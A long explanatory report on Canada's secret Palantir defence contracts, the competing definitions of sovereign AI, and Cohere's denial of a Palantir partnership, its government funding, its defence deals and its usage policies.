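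The trial licence ended on 27 March 2020. That day, DND signed a much larger contract with Palantir's Canadian subsidiary, again for the special forces and again without competition. It was initially worth $14.4 million, and the public did not learn of it for more than five years. Hemmadi (2025) reported it in *The Defence Department had a $14M contract with Palantir*, after DND answered a written question from a Member of Parliament. DND attributed the delay to an error on the government's contracts website. But internal records marked the contract "not for public disclosure", according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Spent $46.8 Million on Secret Palantir Contract for Special Forces*, which summarizes the IJF's findings. That suggests someone meant to keep the contract private, even if there was also a website error.

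DND amended the contract 12 times, paying for more users, more software support and travel by Palantir staff. The last amendment added $5.8 million, bringing the contract's value to $44.4 million. The Deep Dive dates this amendment to March 2025, while The Peak has the amendments continuing until October 2025. The IJF, as quoted by The Canary, gives the value "as of October 2025", which fits either date. Either way, the contract was probably worth at least $38 million in September 2025, when the documents DND gave Parliament put it at $14.4 million.

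DND told the IJF that it had spent $46.8 million on the contract, about $2.4 million more than the last reported value, which is the amount DND had agreed the contract could cost. The Deep Dive does not explain the difference, which could be due to sales tax or a later amendment.

| Start | What DND bought | Contract value | Reported spending | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | One-year Gotham licence, for special forces to assess | $997,434 | None reported | Hemmadi's article, June 2019 |
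| March 2020 | Gotham for special forces | $14.4 million at signing, about $44.4 million by October 2025 | $46.8 million | DND's answer to Parliament, September 2025; IJF report on the amendments, 2026 |
| June 2025 | One-year subscription to a data integration and analytics platform | $3.7 million | None reported | Documents tabled in Parliament, April 2026; Toronto Star report, late May |
| 2026 | Palantir licences | $7.4 million a year | None reported | IJF report, July 2026 |

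The Star's Ballingall found the $3.7 million contract in a list the government had compiled for a Conservative MP who wanted to know about its dealings with AI companies. DND had placed the order under an existing supply arrangement with Palantir. DND also evaluated Palantir's Foundry platform, using it occasionally between May 2022 and March 2024.

Canada's military may also encounter Palantir's software through its alliance with the United States. The Deep Dive reports that DND refused to tell Parliament about any use of it at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, because the information was "proprietary to the United States Government". Canadian air force records show Palantir and another American contractor working on Palantir's Maven system for NORAD's radar. Canadian contracts therefore don't cover all of the company's work on Canadian defence.

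In July, Vescera and Clarke (2026) reported in *Defence department to buy Palantir software for $7.4 million each year* that the government had "inadvertently omitted" to announce the purchase. The government said that Palantir's software supports the air force's rescue operations. The price was twice that of the previous year's subscription, and the purchase gave little sign that DND was retreating from Palantir after the spring's criticism.

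The government had also kept many contracts with other companies secret. Clarke (2026) followed up the Palantir story with *Feds signed $5.4 billion in secret procurement contracts last year*, which gave a total for all the contracts the government had marked as not for public disclosure in the 2025–26 fiscal year. Some of that secrecy is normal in defence. But the government had three times explained a missing Palantir disclosure as an omission or a website error, which made its assurances about the company harder to accept.

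### The objections and Palantir's replies

Critics in Canada probably objected most often to Palantir's work on immigration enforcement. According to The Deep Dive, Palantir has signed more than US$81 million in contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since January 2025. They include US$30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that joins federal databases to track undocumented immigrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says ICE uses a Palantir tool with data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, "to stalk people for arrest". Fortune (2026) reports that the group had earlier gone to court over the use of Medicaid data. Amnesty International has also criticized Palantir's work for ICE.

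Palantir says its technology protects privacy and civil liberties. In June 2025, the company rejected a New York Times report about its role in merging data across US agencies, as Linn (2025) reported in *Palantir slams report, says it 'never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans'*. The denial in that title is narrower than it may seem, because Palantir's customers usually collect the data themselves, and critics also object to lawful uses, including many deportations. Palantir gave a fuller account of the ICE contract in a text that 404 Media published in April 2025. It said ICE's investigators had asked for help because software built specially for them had failed and the new administration wanted faster enforcement. Palantir then spent three weeks building prototypes with them and expanded its contract. This account explains why ICE wanted the software but doesn't address the objection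 that ICE should not have it.

Critics also object to Palantir's role in war. A headline on Truthout's *Palantir* page describes the Pentagon using the company's AI, through Maven, to bomb "thousands of targets in Iran". AFSC (2026), a Quaker peace organisation that campaigns against Palantir, also cites the company's "strategic partnership" with Israel's defence ministry and says the Israeli military reportedly used Palantir's tools in raids in Gaza.

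Palantir has replied more specifically about Iran. One US strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that blamed outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. That reply concerns only the cause of the Minab deaths. Palantir does not deny that armed forces use its products to kill, and Karp told investors in 2025 that its technology helps institutions "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them".

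Karp's politics are a third source of hostility, and that remark is typical of them. On an earnings call in August 2025, he said that "the West is superior" and that he wanted American companies and the US government to have "an unfair advantage". In April 2026, a month before the Star's report, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of a book by Karp. It begins with the claim that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to take part in defending the United States, and includes a warning about "hollow pluralism" in Western countries. A Canadian who agrees with Karp about defending democracies could still wonder whose interests Palantir would put first in a dispute between Ottawa and Washington.

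Canada was already in a trade war with the United States, whose president had repeatedly talked of making Canada the 51st state. This strengthened the fourth objection, that DND should not depend on an American supplier for sensitive software. Critics fear both that the US government could obtain Canadian data and that the supplier could cut off the service.

The first fear concerns the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. As Cosh (2026) explains in *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants*, it allows US authorities to obtain data held by American technology companies, even if it is stored abroad. Jennifer Evans, a Canadian technology consultant, raised this point with the Star. For Gotham, DND has a fairly good answer. It told Hemmadi in 2025 that the special forces ran the software only on closed, classified networks in secure facilities, and that Palantir had no access to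 the information. If that is right, Palantir holds nothing that a US court could order it to hand over. But outsiders can't check this, and the assurance covered Gotham, not the platform that DND subscribed to in June 2025. If that platform runs on computers controlled by Palantir or an American cloud company, the law is a more serious worry.

A closed network gives less protection against the second danger. The software would not stop working immediately if relations broke down, but DND would still need Palantir for support, updates and new licences. Palantir did not respond when The Logic asked about this risk in July.

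### The political reaction

Defence Minister David McGuinty defended the $3.7 million contract that week at a military trade show in Ottawa. He told reporters it was a "legitimate procurement" from Palantir Canada, which he called a Canadian company and a subsidiary of the global firm. He also promised to look at "this question of data sovereignty", meaning Canada's control over its sensitive data.

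McGuinty was right that DND had bought from a Canadian subsidiary, and the official record of the 2019 contract lists the vendor's country as Canada. But that doesn't establish who controls the company or which country's laws apply to it. It is similarly unclear which firms count as Canadian under the government's promise to raise their share of defence purchases from 43% to 70% over ten years. An article in Policy Options (2026), a Canadian public policy magazine, argued that the strategy never defines a Canadian company, and that this matters especially for software. If the government went by the vendor's address, purchases from Palantir's Canadian subsidiary would count toward the target.

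Stephen Fuhr, the junior minister for defence procurement, broadly defined the aim as "economic benefit to Canada", whether from a Canadian company or a foreign one that invests there, when he spoke to MPs on 3 June (House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence, *Evidence*, 2026). His examples of foreign companies, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had thousands of workers in Canada. Palantir had five in Ottawa in 2019, according to Hemmadi, though it may well have hired more since.

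Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), said that the special forces contract could threaten Carney's plans for data sovereignty. Palantir called his comments "inaccurate and baseless" (Vescera, *NDP's Lewis slams secret federal contract with Palantir*, 5 June 2026).

Conservatives focused on secrecy and cost. On 9 June Senator Yonah Martin asked why DND had reportedly understated the cost of a Palantir contract by about $30 million, the difference between the special forces contract's first and last reported values. The government's representative, Pierre Moreau, replied that the contract went to a Canadian branch after "an open and competitive bidding process", according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026). That contradicts the records The Deep Dive describes, in which DND justified the lack of competition by saying that only Palantir could meet its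 key requirement. Moreau may have been thinking of the newer purchase under the supply arrangement, but Martin was clearly asking about the older contract.

The social media posts about Cohere appeared in the last week of May, the same week as McGuinty's remarks. BetaKit published Cohere's denial the day before the IJF's article about Lewis. The news about DND may have increased interest in an old report that linked a Canadian company to Palantir, but no source shows that it prompted the posts. Fournier's attack on Cohere came about two weeks before the Star's report, so the DND news cannot have revived the old report on its own. There is also no sign that Cohere was involved in DND's Palantir contracts.

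### The case for buying Canadian

Some critics wanted DND to replace Palantir with a Canadian supplier. Vigier (2026) argued in *Canada's AI strategy shouldn't include secret Palantir bills* that the government was already a serious buyer of AI, but that it "buys American" and "buys quietly". He proposed that every department spend a fixed share of its AI budget on products that Canadians control, and publish the results each quarter. He also pointed out that the Ontario Provincial Police have used Gotham since 2015, so the problem is not confined to the federal government. Vigier runs Caseway, a Vancouver company that wants to sell such software, and tells readers to weigh his motives accordingly.

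Canadian companies sell intelligence software, but their products are not yet obvious substitutes for Palantir's. *The Canadian companies trying to break Palantir's grip on intelligence software* (Reevely, 2026) describes a visit to Anvil, an Ottawa company with nearly 100 employees. Anvil's Armoury software puts ship positions, news stories and other information on a single map, so analysts can look for patterns without switching between databases. A second product, Forge, helps users plan and monitor drones and other sensors. Anvil had one publicly disclosed DND contract, worth just under $3 million. Caseway, another Canadian company, had only 15 employees, while Palantir's market value was more than US$300 billion.

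Anvil's chief executive, Samuel Witherspoon, told Reevely that Canada has only one defence customer, and that a company either wins it or loses everything. This makes it hard for a small firm to grow gradually. DND also has a reason to stay with Palantir, because allied armed forces and NATO use the company's software, and shared systems make joint operations easier. That argument gets stronger with each ally that signs up, so it could become harder for DND to switch while it waits for a Canadian product to mature. Fuhr has nonetheless mused about having Canadian suppliers take over, according to Reevely.

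Replacing Palantir would remove only a small part of DND's dependence on American technology. Cosh calculated that by early October 2026 the department had signed $67.7 million in new contracts that year with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, up from $30.3 million in all of 2025. All three are subject to the same US data law as Palantir but don't attract the same anger, so Palantir's nationality alone cannot explain the dispute.

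### The search for alternatives in Europe

European governments were having a similar argument. In November, the Reuters article *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported that defence ministries there were looking for alternatives to Palantir and wanted to depend less on American technology. Germany and France have both been wary of Palantir's products, according to Reevely.

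Britain moved closer to Palantir under Keir Starmer's government, and also had trouble with disclosure. The Ministry of Defence gave the company a £240 million contract without competition in December 2025, then failed to publish it as the law required. The ministry blamed an "admin error", according to *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026).

Poland chose Palantir while its neighbours were looking at other suppliers. On 27 November, eleven days after the Reuters report, Poland signed a five-year agreement worth about US$300 million for software to help military commanders make decisions, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). The Polish defence minister called the agreement a "watershed moment" for the country's armed forces.

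## Why would a tie to Palantir matter to a company that sells sovereign AI?

Cohere sells its AI partly as a way for governments and companies to depend less on American suppliers. A partnership with Palantir, an American company, would weaken that pitch even if no customer's data left Canada. People use the word "sovereign" in at least four ways, and a Cohere model running on Palantir's software would still fit some of them but not others.

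### Four meanings of sovereign AI

Canada has no single, general definition of sovereign AI. *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty*, an undated BetaKit opinion piece, argues that the government let its funding decisions define the term and applied the label unevenly. *Big businesses see sovereign AI as an edge* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by Cohere, of 508 decision-makers at companies with more than US$1 billion in annual revenue. Most associated the term with local or national control, and just over a quarter with reducing foreign dependence, but a third could not really define it.

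Four tests come up most often:

- Ownership: a domestic company supplies the technology.
- Location: the computers and the data are inside the country.
- Jurisdiction: only domestic courts can order someone to hand over the data.
- Control: the customer, or someone it trusts at home, runs the system, and nobody abroad can interfere with it.

The federal government divides digital sovereignty differently when it discusses its own systems. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Geist (2026) describes a briefing note from Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, that lists technological sovereignty (not relying too heavily on foreign-controlled vendors), operational sovereignty (running services without foreign interference) and data sovereignty (keeping data under the country's "jurisdiction and control"). A Palantir partnership would count against Cohere most clearly on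 technological sovereignty.

### Testing a Cohere model on Palantir's software

Norval Pumps, the hypothetical Ontario manufacturer, tried a Cohere model on Palantir software in its own data centre. The trial passes the location test. It mostly passes the control test, because Norval's staff run both products, though they need Palantir for updates and new licences. It fails the ownership test because Palantir is American.

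Jurisdiction is more complicated, and the main worry is again the US CLOUD Act. Geist, a Canadian law professor, explains that the Act's reach depends on whether a company has strong enough links to the United States for a US court to give it a binding order, and whether the company has the data in its possession, custody or control. Ownership is not the test. A US court could certainly give Palantir an order, but Palantir doesn't hold Norval's records and would have nothing to hand over. Norval itself might have to comply with such an order if it had American operations.

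The same reasoning applies to Cohere, whose Canadian nationality gives its customers less legal protection than they may assume. Sobowale reported that in November 2025 a US court refused to dismiss a copyright suit that fourteen publishers had brought against the company. That is a different kind of case, but it shows that American courts can reach Cohere. Private deployment protects customers better than Cohere's nationality does, because Cohere never holds their data. Cohere also offers dedicated systems that it or someone else manages for the customer, and the protection these give depends on who can access the data.

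Suppose Norval asks Palantir to host everything on an American cloud company's computers in Toronto. The software and the model are the same, and the data is still in Ontario. But Palantir now runs the system, and companies that must obey US courts hold the records. The arrangement still passes the location test, but it fails on control and probably on jurisdiction.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Location | Whose courts can reach the data | Who runs it |
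|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer runs Cohere's model alone in its own data centre | Canadian company with foreign investors | Canada | Canada's, and US courts if the customer has strong US links | Customer |
| Customer runs Cohere's model and Palantir's software on its own closed network | Cohere Canadian, Palantir American | Canada | The same | Customer |
| Palantir hosts both products | Cohere Canadian, Palantir American | Canada | Canada's and the United States' | Palantir |
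| An American data-centre company hosts Cohere's model, without Palantir | Model Canadian, data centre American | Canada | Canada's, and probably the United States' | Depends on the contract, but the American company operates the machines |

Adding Palantir's software to a closed network changes less than moving Cohere's model into an American company's data centre. The Treasury Board, which sets the rules for federal departments, takes a similar view. Under its framework, according to Geist, the government has full legal control only if it runs a service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. A department that runs American software itself could meet the first condition.

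These tests also don't specify whose sovereignty counts. If a US agency ran a Cohere model on Palantir software in its own building, the agency would control its AI and its data. The arrangement would be sovereign for the United States, but it would not make Canada more independent.

### The federal definition of November 2026

In late November 2026 the government published its most precise definition so far, as part of new rules for the AI Compute Access Fund. This $1 billion fund helps Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees pay for the computing power they need to develop AI. According to McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, a "sovereign" provider must meet these conditions:

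- it is incorporated and registered in Canada;
- Canadians own and operate it;
- its governance and decision-making authority are in Canada;
- it processes and stores data in Canada.

The programme guide that Geist quotes also requires the provider's computing infrastructure to be in Canada and calls for "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority". The government has not explained how it will judge that authority.

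The sovereign label can save a provider's customers a lot of money. Riehl (2026) reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* that the fund pays up to 80% of eligible costs if a company uses a sovereign provider and up to 50% otherwise. At the maximum rates, a company with a $1 million bill would pay $200,000 with a sovereign provider and $500,000 with the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign one. In the fund's first phase, which opened in March 2025, both kinds of provider qualified for the same 67% if the machines and data stayed in Canada. The government now considers ownership and control as well as location.

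No one is known to have applied the new definition to Palantir, so applying it here is inference. If Palantir's Canadian subsidiary sold computing power, it would almost certainly not meet the definition, because its parent is American. Defence Minister David McGuinty called the subsidiary a Canadian company in May, but that would not be enough under the fund's rules. If Palantir hosted a Cohere model, the arrangement would qualify for 50% at most.

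However, the conditions apply to the supplier of the computers, not to the software that runs on them. A company could apparently rent machines from a qualifying Canadian provider, run Palantir's software and a Cohere model on them, and still receive the 80% rate for the computing. Norval's trial would fall outside the definition because Norval used its own servers.

It is also unclear whether Cohere would qualify as a sovereign provider if it applied. It is incorporated in Canada, but it has more than 60 investors, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). Major investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group, a large retailer.

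For now, the definition has little direct effect on Cohere's sales. A government spokesperson told McIntyre that it applies only to the fund's subsidy, although "the principle is consistent" elsewhere. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants the government to use similar criteria when it awards federal contracts. If the government did that and extended the criteria to software, Cohere would have an advantage on its own that it could lose on a product sold jointly with Palantir.

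### What Canada has invested in Cohere

In 2024, the federal government supported Cohere by providing $240 million of the $725 million cost of a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Sobowale places this funding within the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, a $2 billion federal programme.

In August 2025 two Canadian ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to explore where the public service could use the company's technology and how Canada could export AI. The government did not announce a purchase or state an amount of money for Cohere. One of the ministers, Joël Lightbound, called the agreement a chance to explore how sovereign AI could "protect our digital sovereignty". Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, also promised "sovereign AI solutions", and in the next sentence described Cohere as "a Canadian-headquartered company". The pitch for Cohere therefore relied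 on the company's nationality as well as on where its software runs.

On 4 June 2026, the day BetaKit published Cohere's denial, the government released its national AI strategy, *AI for All*. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) describes it as a ten-year plan focused on technological sovereignty and public trust. The strategy called for sovereign infrastructure to operate under Canadian control and law, but left the definition of "control" to later rules. It also added $700 million to the compute fund. Cohere had confirmed its position to BetaKit two days earlier, after a week of social media posts, so the shared date may well be a coincidence.

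The largest commitment came after the denial, in October, when the government said it would buy up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares in stages. At the $35.7 billion valuation reported for that funding round, this would give it less than 5% of the company. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return. By 2030 it will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure there. It will also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest in research partnerships and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

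These published conditions don't restrict whom Cohere may sell to or work with, and they don't require that Canadians own most of it. The government therefore asked less of Cohere in October than of sovereign computing providers a month later. A Palantir partnership would not breach the published conditions, but it could embarrass the government, which had presented Cohere as a way to gain independence.

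### Cohere's dependence on CoreWeave

Cohere chose to work with CoreWeave, an American company that builds and runs AI data centres, on the Cambridge data centre. That gave critics a better-documented example of Cohere's reliance on American companies than Palantir did. Geoff Gordon, chief executive of the Calgary cloud company Denvr Dataworks, told The Logic in 2025 that it was "just ridiculous" for the federal money to flow to a US firm. Denvr would gain if the government favoured Canadian providers, but the objection is still reasonable.

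Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst told The Logic that he hoped Canadian companies would someday offer the same type of infrastructure as CoreWeave, Cohere's American supplier, implying that none could yet. Sobowale names two Canadian alternatives, ThinkOn and Cerio, but adds that neither uses the same technology as CoreWeave, which has access to Nvidia's graphics chips through a partnership. The government had not required Cohere to choose a Canadian supplier, and it accepted CoreWeave, which was probably the quicker choice.

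The opinion piece in BetaKit calls the decision "commercially rational" but says that it puts important authority over the data centre outside Canada. If US officials demanded data from the site, CoreWeave would have to respond, even though the machines were in Ontario. The data it could disclose would depend partly on who held the encryption keys. The project passes a test of sovereignty based on location but does poorly on ownership and control. It would presumably not count as sovereign under the compute fund's new rules, but Cohere received its $240 million before that fund existed.

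Cohere depends on the United States much more through CoreWeave, and through the American chips that nearly every AI company needs, than it would through a short, unpaid pilot with Palantir. The claim about Palantir also drew attention for other reasons, including Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement and its contracts with Canada's defence department.

At an event in September 2026, Cohere's Michael Pelosi and Microsoft's John Weigelt both said that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control instead of building everything at home (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). This position is sensible, and it makes the CoreWeave deal easier to defend. It would do the same for some deals with Palantir, provided that the customer kept control of the model and the data.

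### What independence from the US was worth in 2026

Cohere's independence became easier to sell in the second week of June, a few days after the denial. The US government issued an export control order citing national security, and Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to comply. Businesses and governments that had planned to use them could see how quickly they might lose access to an AI model because of a US government decision.

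Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that the company had since received a "huge number of inbounds", or inquiries, from businesses that wanted to diversify their suppliers, and a large number from governments, especially outside the United States and China. Riehl (2026) reported her remarks on 16 June in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Pineau gave no figures, and the inquiries may not have led to sales. But the effect was probably real, since Augure, a smaller Toronto AI company, also reported a large increase in inquiries.

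If a buyer runs Cohere's model on its own servers, the model should keep working whatever the US government decides. But if the buyer's staff can reach the model only through Palantir's software, a US restriction on that software could still disrupt their work. The risk would be much smaller if the connection to Palantir were optional.

Independence was also a large part of Cohere's plan to merge with Aleph Alpha. Cohere called the planned company the "first transatlantic sovereign AI solution" and said it would have more than 1,000 employees. The merger was reported as a $20 billion deal (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). When the companies announced their plans in April, Schwarz Group intended to provide €500 million in financing, according to *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

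The merger makes it harder to define sovereignty by national ownership, because a company with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin is not purely Canadian or German. "Sovereign" here comes closer to meaning "not dependent on the United States or China". In its September announcement, Cohere (2026) promised governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty, which suggests it expected customers or governments to ask who would be in charge. A Palantir partnership would have been awkward in Germany, where the government has been wary of Palantir's products, though there is no sign that the subject came up in the merger talks.

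Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed in September, and it does not appear to have closed. On 29 October, Cohere was "in the final steps" of acquiring Aleph Alpha, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026). Neither company is known to have announced the merger's completion by early December.

Cohere had commercial reasons to want a connection with Palantir as well as reasons to avoid one. Britain and Poland have both bought Palantir's software for their armed forces, and a Cohere model that worked well with it might appeal to customers like them. A partnership could also have helped Cohere reach US agencies.

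### Did these interests motivate the denial?

Cohere's sovereign image was plausibly one reason it answered the posts about Palantir, but no public evidence confirms this. By early June the company had accepted federal money, signed the memorandum with Ottawa and announced the German merger. It had left the 2024 report unchallenged for about eighteen months, during which the claim had become more damaging. Cohere may also have been tired of questions about a trial that led to nothing further.

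Some of the interests arose too late to explain the denial. Washington's order, the inquiries that followed it and the compute fund's new definition all came after BetaKit's article. The federal share purchase came almost five months later, and it is not known whether Cohere and the government were already discussing it in early June.

Cohere had reason to dispute or play down a damaging claim whether or not it was true, so its motive is weak evidence that the denial is false. Its public funding and pending merger also gave it a reason to be accurate, because a false denial would probably have done more harm than admitting to an old partnership. This argument is strongest for the statement that Palantir is not a customer or partner. It is weaker for the description of the pilot as short and unpaid, because Cohere could leave out unflattering details with little risk that anyone would notice.

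## What military and intelligence work does Cohere accept?

Cohere denied a partnership with Palantir but did not rule out defence work. On 28 May 2026, the same week as the social media posts about Palantir, news came out that Calian, an Ottawa technology services firm, would add Cohere's North to its military operations and training systems. Hemmadi (2026), in *Calian to work with Cohere on AI tools for defence*, called Cohere "an AI of choice" for companies trying to sell to the Canadian Armed Forces. BetaKit likewise wrote in its article on the denial that Cohere was "not shying away" from the military.

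The table lists Cohere's known defence and intelligence deals as of early December 2026.

| Organisation | Date | What the AI is for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's cyber intelligence agency | In place by October 2024 | Not public | Contract; unclear whether it is still in force |
| Second Front Systems, US | June 2025 | Second Front offers Cohere's tools to its own clients | Signed distribution deal; no users named |
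| Thales Canada, French-owned | December 2025 | Maintenance and support of Canadian navy ships | Signed contract; navy task order announced in October 2026 |
| ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems (TKMS), Germany | By March 2026 | Not described | Signed contract, according to BetaKit; TKMS won Canada's submarine competition in July |
| Hanwha, South Korea | By March 2026 | Not described | Signed deal; Hanwha lost the same competition |
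| Saab, Sweden | March 2026 | Data analysis, maintenance and in-flight processing for surveillance aircraft | Signed agreement to develop tools; linked to a possible sale to Canada |
| Calian, Canada | May 2026 | North in military operations and training systems | Agreement; integration planned |

### What the AI is meant to do

The public knows least about the CSE contract. Hemmadi found it in a memo dated 1 October 2024 that officials had prepared for then prime minister Justin Trudeau before a meeting with Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez. The partly redacted memo noted that customers could run Cohere's models on their own premises, but it gave no details of the work for CSE. Cohere declined to comment, and CSE cited national security.

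David Ferris, a former Canadian infantry officer who runs Cohere's public sector business, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that LLMs could sort through "huge volumes of multi-source information", including satellite images and transcripts of intercepted communications. Palantir's software does similar work for intelligence agencies. Ferris also said that Cohere had tuned models for clients in "the commercial and national security space".

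Cohere does more ordinary work for Thales, supplying AI agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps of a task on their own. Thales maintains more than 100 vessels for the Canadian military, from Arctic patrol ships to tugboats. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI*, the navy wants technology that will help it schedule preventive maintenance, move parts to where crews need them and train workers to fix critical systems.

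In October 2026, Thales announced a navy task order for the first use of such agents in the navy's maintenance and support work. The agents will automate some support tasks and coordinate workflows under human oversight, according to WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, a copy of the Thales press release. The release mentions predictive maintenance and faster operational planning only as future possibilities.

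Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang had described the deal more ambitiously in 2025, saying the system would "analyze complex naval environments in real time" and "deliver actionable intelligence at operational speed". That sounds more like helping to operate a ship than helping to maintain one. The two companies also plan joint research on other defence uses, so the work may move in that direction. So far, the navy is known to have ordered only maintenance and support.

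Cohere's agreement with Saab comes closer to military operations. It covers GlobalEye, an early-warning surveillance system built into Bombardier jets. *Cohere to work with Saab on AI for military aircraft* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the AI could help process information during flights. Saab called the agreement "directly connected to the GlobalEye opportunity in Canada", although it could also use the technology in aircraft for other countries. At that point the companies were still planning the tools, and Canada had not ordered the aircraft.

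Cohere signed deals with both companies competing to sell submarines to the Canadian navy, so it stood to gain whichever won. Canada chose TKMS over Hanwha in July 2026 (Magnier, 2026, *Canada picks German company to build new submarine fleet*). Singsit (2026, *Canada selects TKMS' Type 212CD for new submarine fleet*) calls TKMS the "preferred supplier", which usually means that the final purchase contract has not yet been signed. Neither Hemmadi nor BetaKit says what Cohere's AI would do for the submarines.

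### Why foreign defence companies seek out Cohere

Foreign defence companies have a financial reason to work with Cohere. Canada's Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy requires a company that wins a large defence contract to do business in Canada worth as much as the contract, according to BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push*. Buying technology from a Canadian AI company can help meet that obligation.

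Thales Canada won a contract of that size in 2017 to maintain Arctic patrol ships and support ships, with extensions that could bring it to $5.2 billion. In 2023 a joint venture between Thales's Canadian and Australian subsidiaries won another, worth $450 million, for smaller vessels. By December 2025 Thales had met most of its obligations, but the government's latest estimate showed about $21.3 million remaining. Thales told Hemmadi that the Cohere contract would help. It did not disclose the contract's value, so it is unclear how much of the remainder the contract will cover.

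Bidders have a similar incentive before they win a contract, because a Canadian partner helps them show how they would meet the obligation. The government's purchasing rules therefore encourage foreign defence companies to find a partner like Cohere, which explains why it has so many of them as partners even though it sells independence from foreign suppliers. Some of the deals may have more to do with winning a contract than with the quality of the technology.

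There is no sign that Palantir had the same motive. Its contracts with Canada's defence department were far smaller than Thales's, and Cohere said the 2024 pilot was a response to a prospective customer's request.

### What Cohere's rules forbid

Hemmadi reported in June 2025 that Cohere's policies did not explicitly prohibit military or intelligence use, and summarized the company's terms from September 2022. Those terms, Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022), ban activities in which the use or failure of its product "would reasonably be expected to result in death", serious injury, or severe environmental or property damage. They give "the creation or operation of weaponry" as an example. They also ban work that falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports, which would exclude a good deal of American defence work. However, if a customer's subscription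 agreement conflicts with these terms, the agreement prevails, so a defence customer could negotiate different rules.

Cohere already had a newer policy when Hemmadi's article came out. Cohere's *Usage Policy*, last updated on 21 November 2024, applies to all its products and users. It prohibits:

- activities that "relate to the production, sale, trafficking, or marketing of weapons";
- "illegal profiling or surveillance, including spyware or communications surveillance", and predictive policing, which means estimating a person's risk of committing a crime;
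- activities in which the product's use or failure "could reasonably be expected to result in death", harm to health, or severe damage;
- automated decisions about individuals that affect their rights, safety or access to essential services, in fields such as migration and law enforcement.

Cohere exempts "backoffice uses", such as summarizing documents, from the last two prohibitions.

The newer policy is stricter in one respect, since "could" covers more situations than "would". But Cohere dropped weaponry as an example of a dangerous use, and the separate rule on weapons covers making and selling them but doesn't mention operating them. The policy doesn't mention armed forces or intelligence agencies. By contrast, the *Usage Policy* of Mistral AI, a French competitor, lists "military and warfare" among the high-risk activities for which it prohibits content.

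Cohere's deal with Thales fits its policy more clearly than its deal with CSE, because summarizing repair records looks like back-office work. Whether the CSE deal fits depends on how much of the surveillance rule the word "illegal" covers. If it covers the whole rule, as seems likely, a lawful intelligence agency may use the model on intercepted messages. Otherwise, Cohere has banned all communications surveillance, including the kind of work Ferris described to the Senate.

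The submarine deals are the hardest to reconcile with the policy. Military submarines carry torpedoes, so an agreement to support a bid to sell submarines seems to "relate to" the sale of weapons. Cohere may interpret the rule as covering only illegal trade, because the same sentence deals with trafficking and controlled substances. Its contract with TKMS, which is not public, may also contain different terms.

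### Would the rules have excluded Palantir?

Cohere's usage policy would probably not have excluded Palantir, because it mostly restricts how people use the models rather than who may buy them. Norval Pumps, the invented manufacturer, could use a Cohere model on Palantir's software to search its repair records without violating the policy.

The policy would rule out some of Palantir's best-known work. Choosing targets for air strikes could result in death, and fully automated deportation decisions would break the rule on decisions about individuals. The app that US immigration officers reportedly use is a less clear case, since it picks out neighbourhoods. The back-office exemption might cover an officer who asked an LLM to summarize a file but made the decision personally.

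Cohere's rules could also prohibit some commercial uses. One of Palantir's customers used Claude to automate underwriting. Doing the same with a Cohere model might break the policy if the insurance is for individuals and no person makes the final decision.

A commercial restriction might have been a bigger obstacle to working with Palantir. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), which covers its online service, forbids any use that benefits a direct competitor. Its definition of a competitor includes any organisation that "offers large language models for license or sale". Palantir sells access to other developers' models, so Cohere could reasonably apply the rule to it, though Cohere could also waive the rule for a company it wanted to work with. The agreement dates from April 2025, after the pilot began, but the 2022 terms already barred direct competitors unless they had Cohere's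 written consent.

### Enforcing the rules on a customer's own machines

Cohere can enforce its rules directly when it hosts the model. The agreement for its online service allows it to monitor customers' use, ask to inspect their applications and suspend their access at any time.

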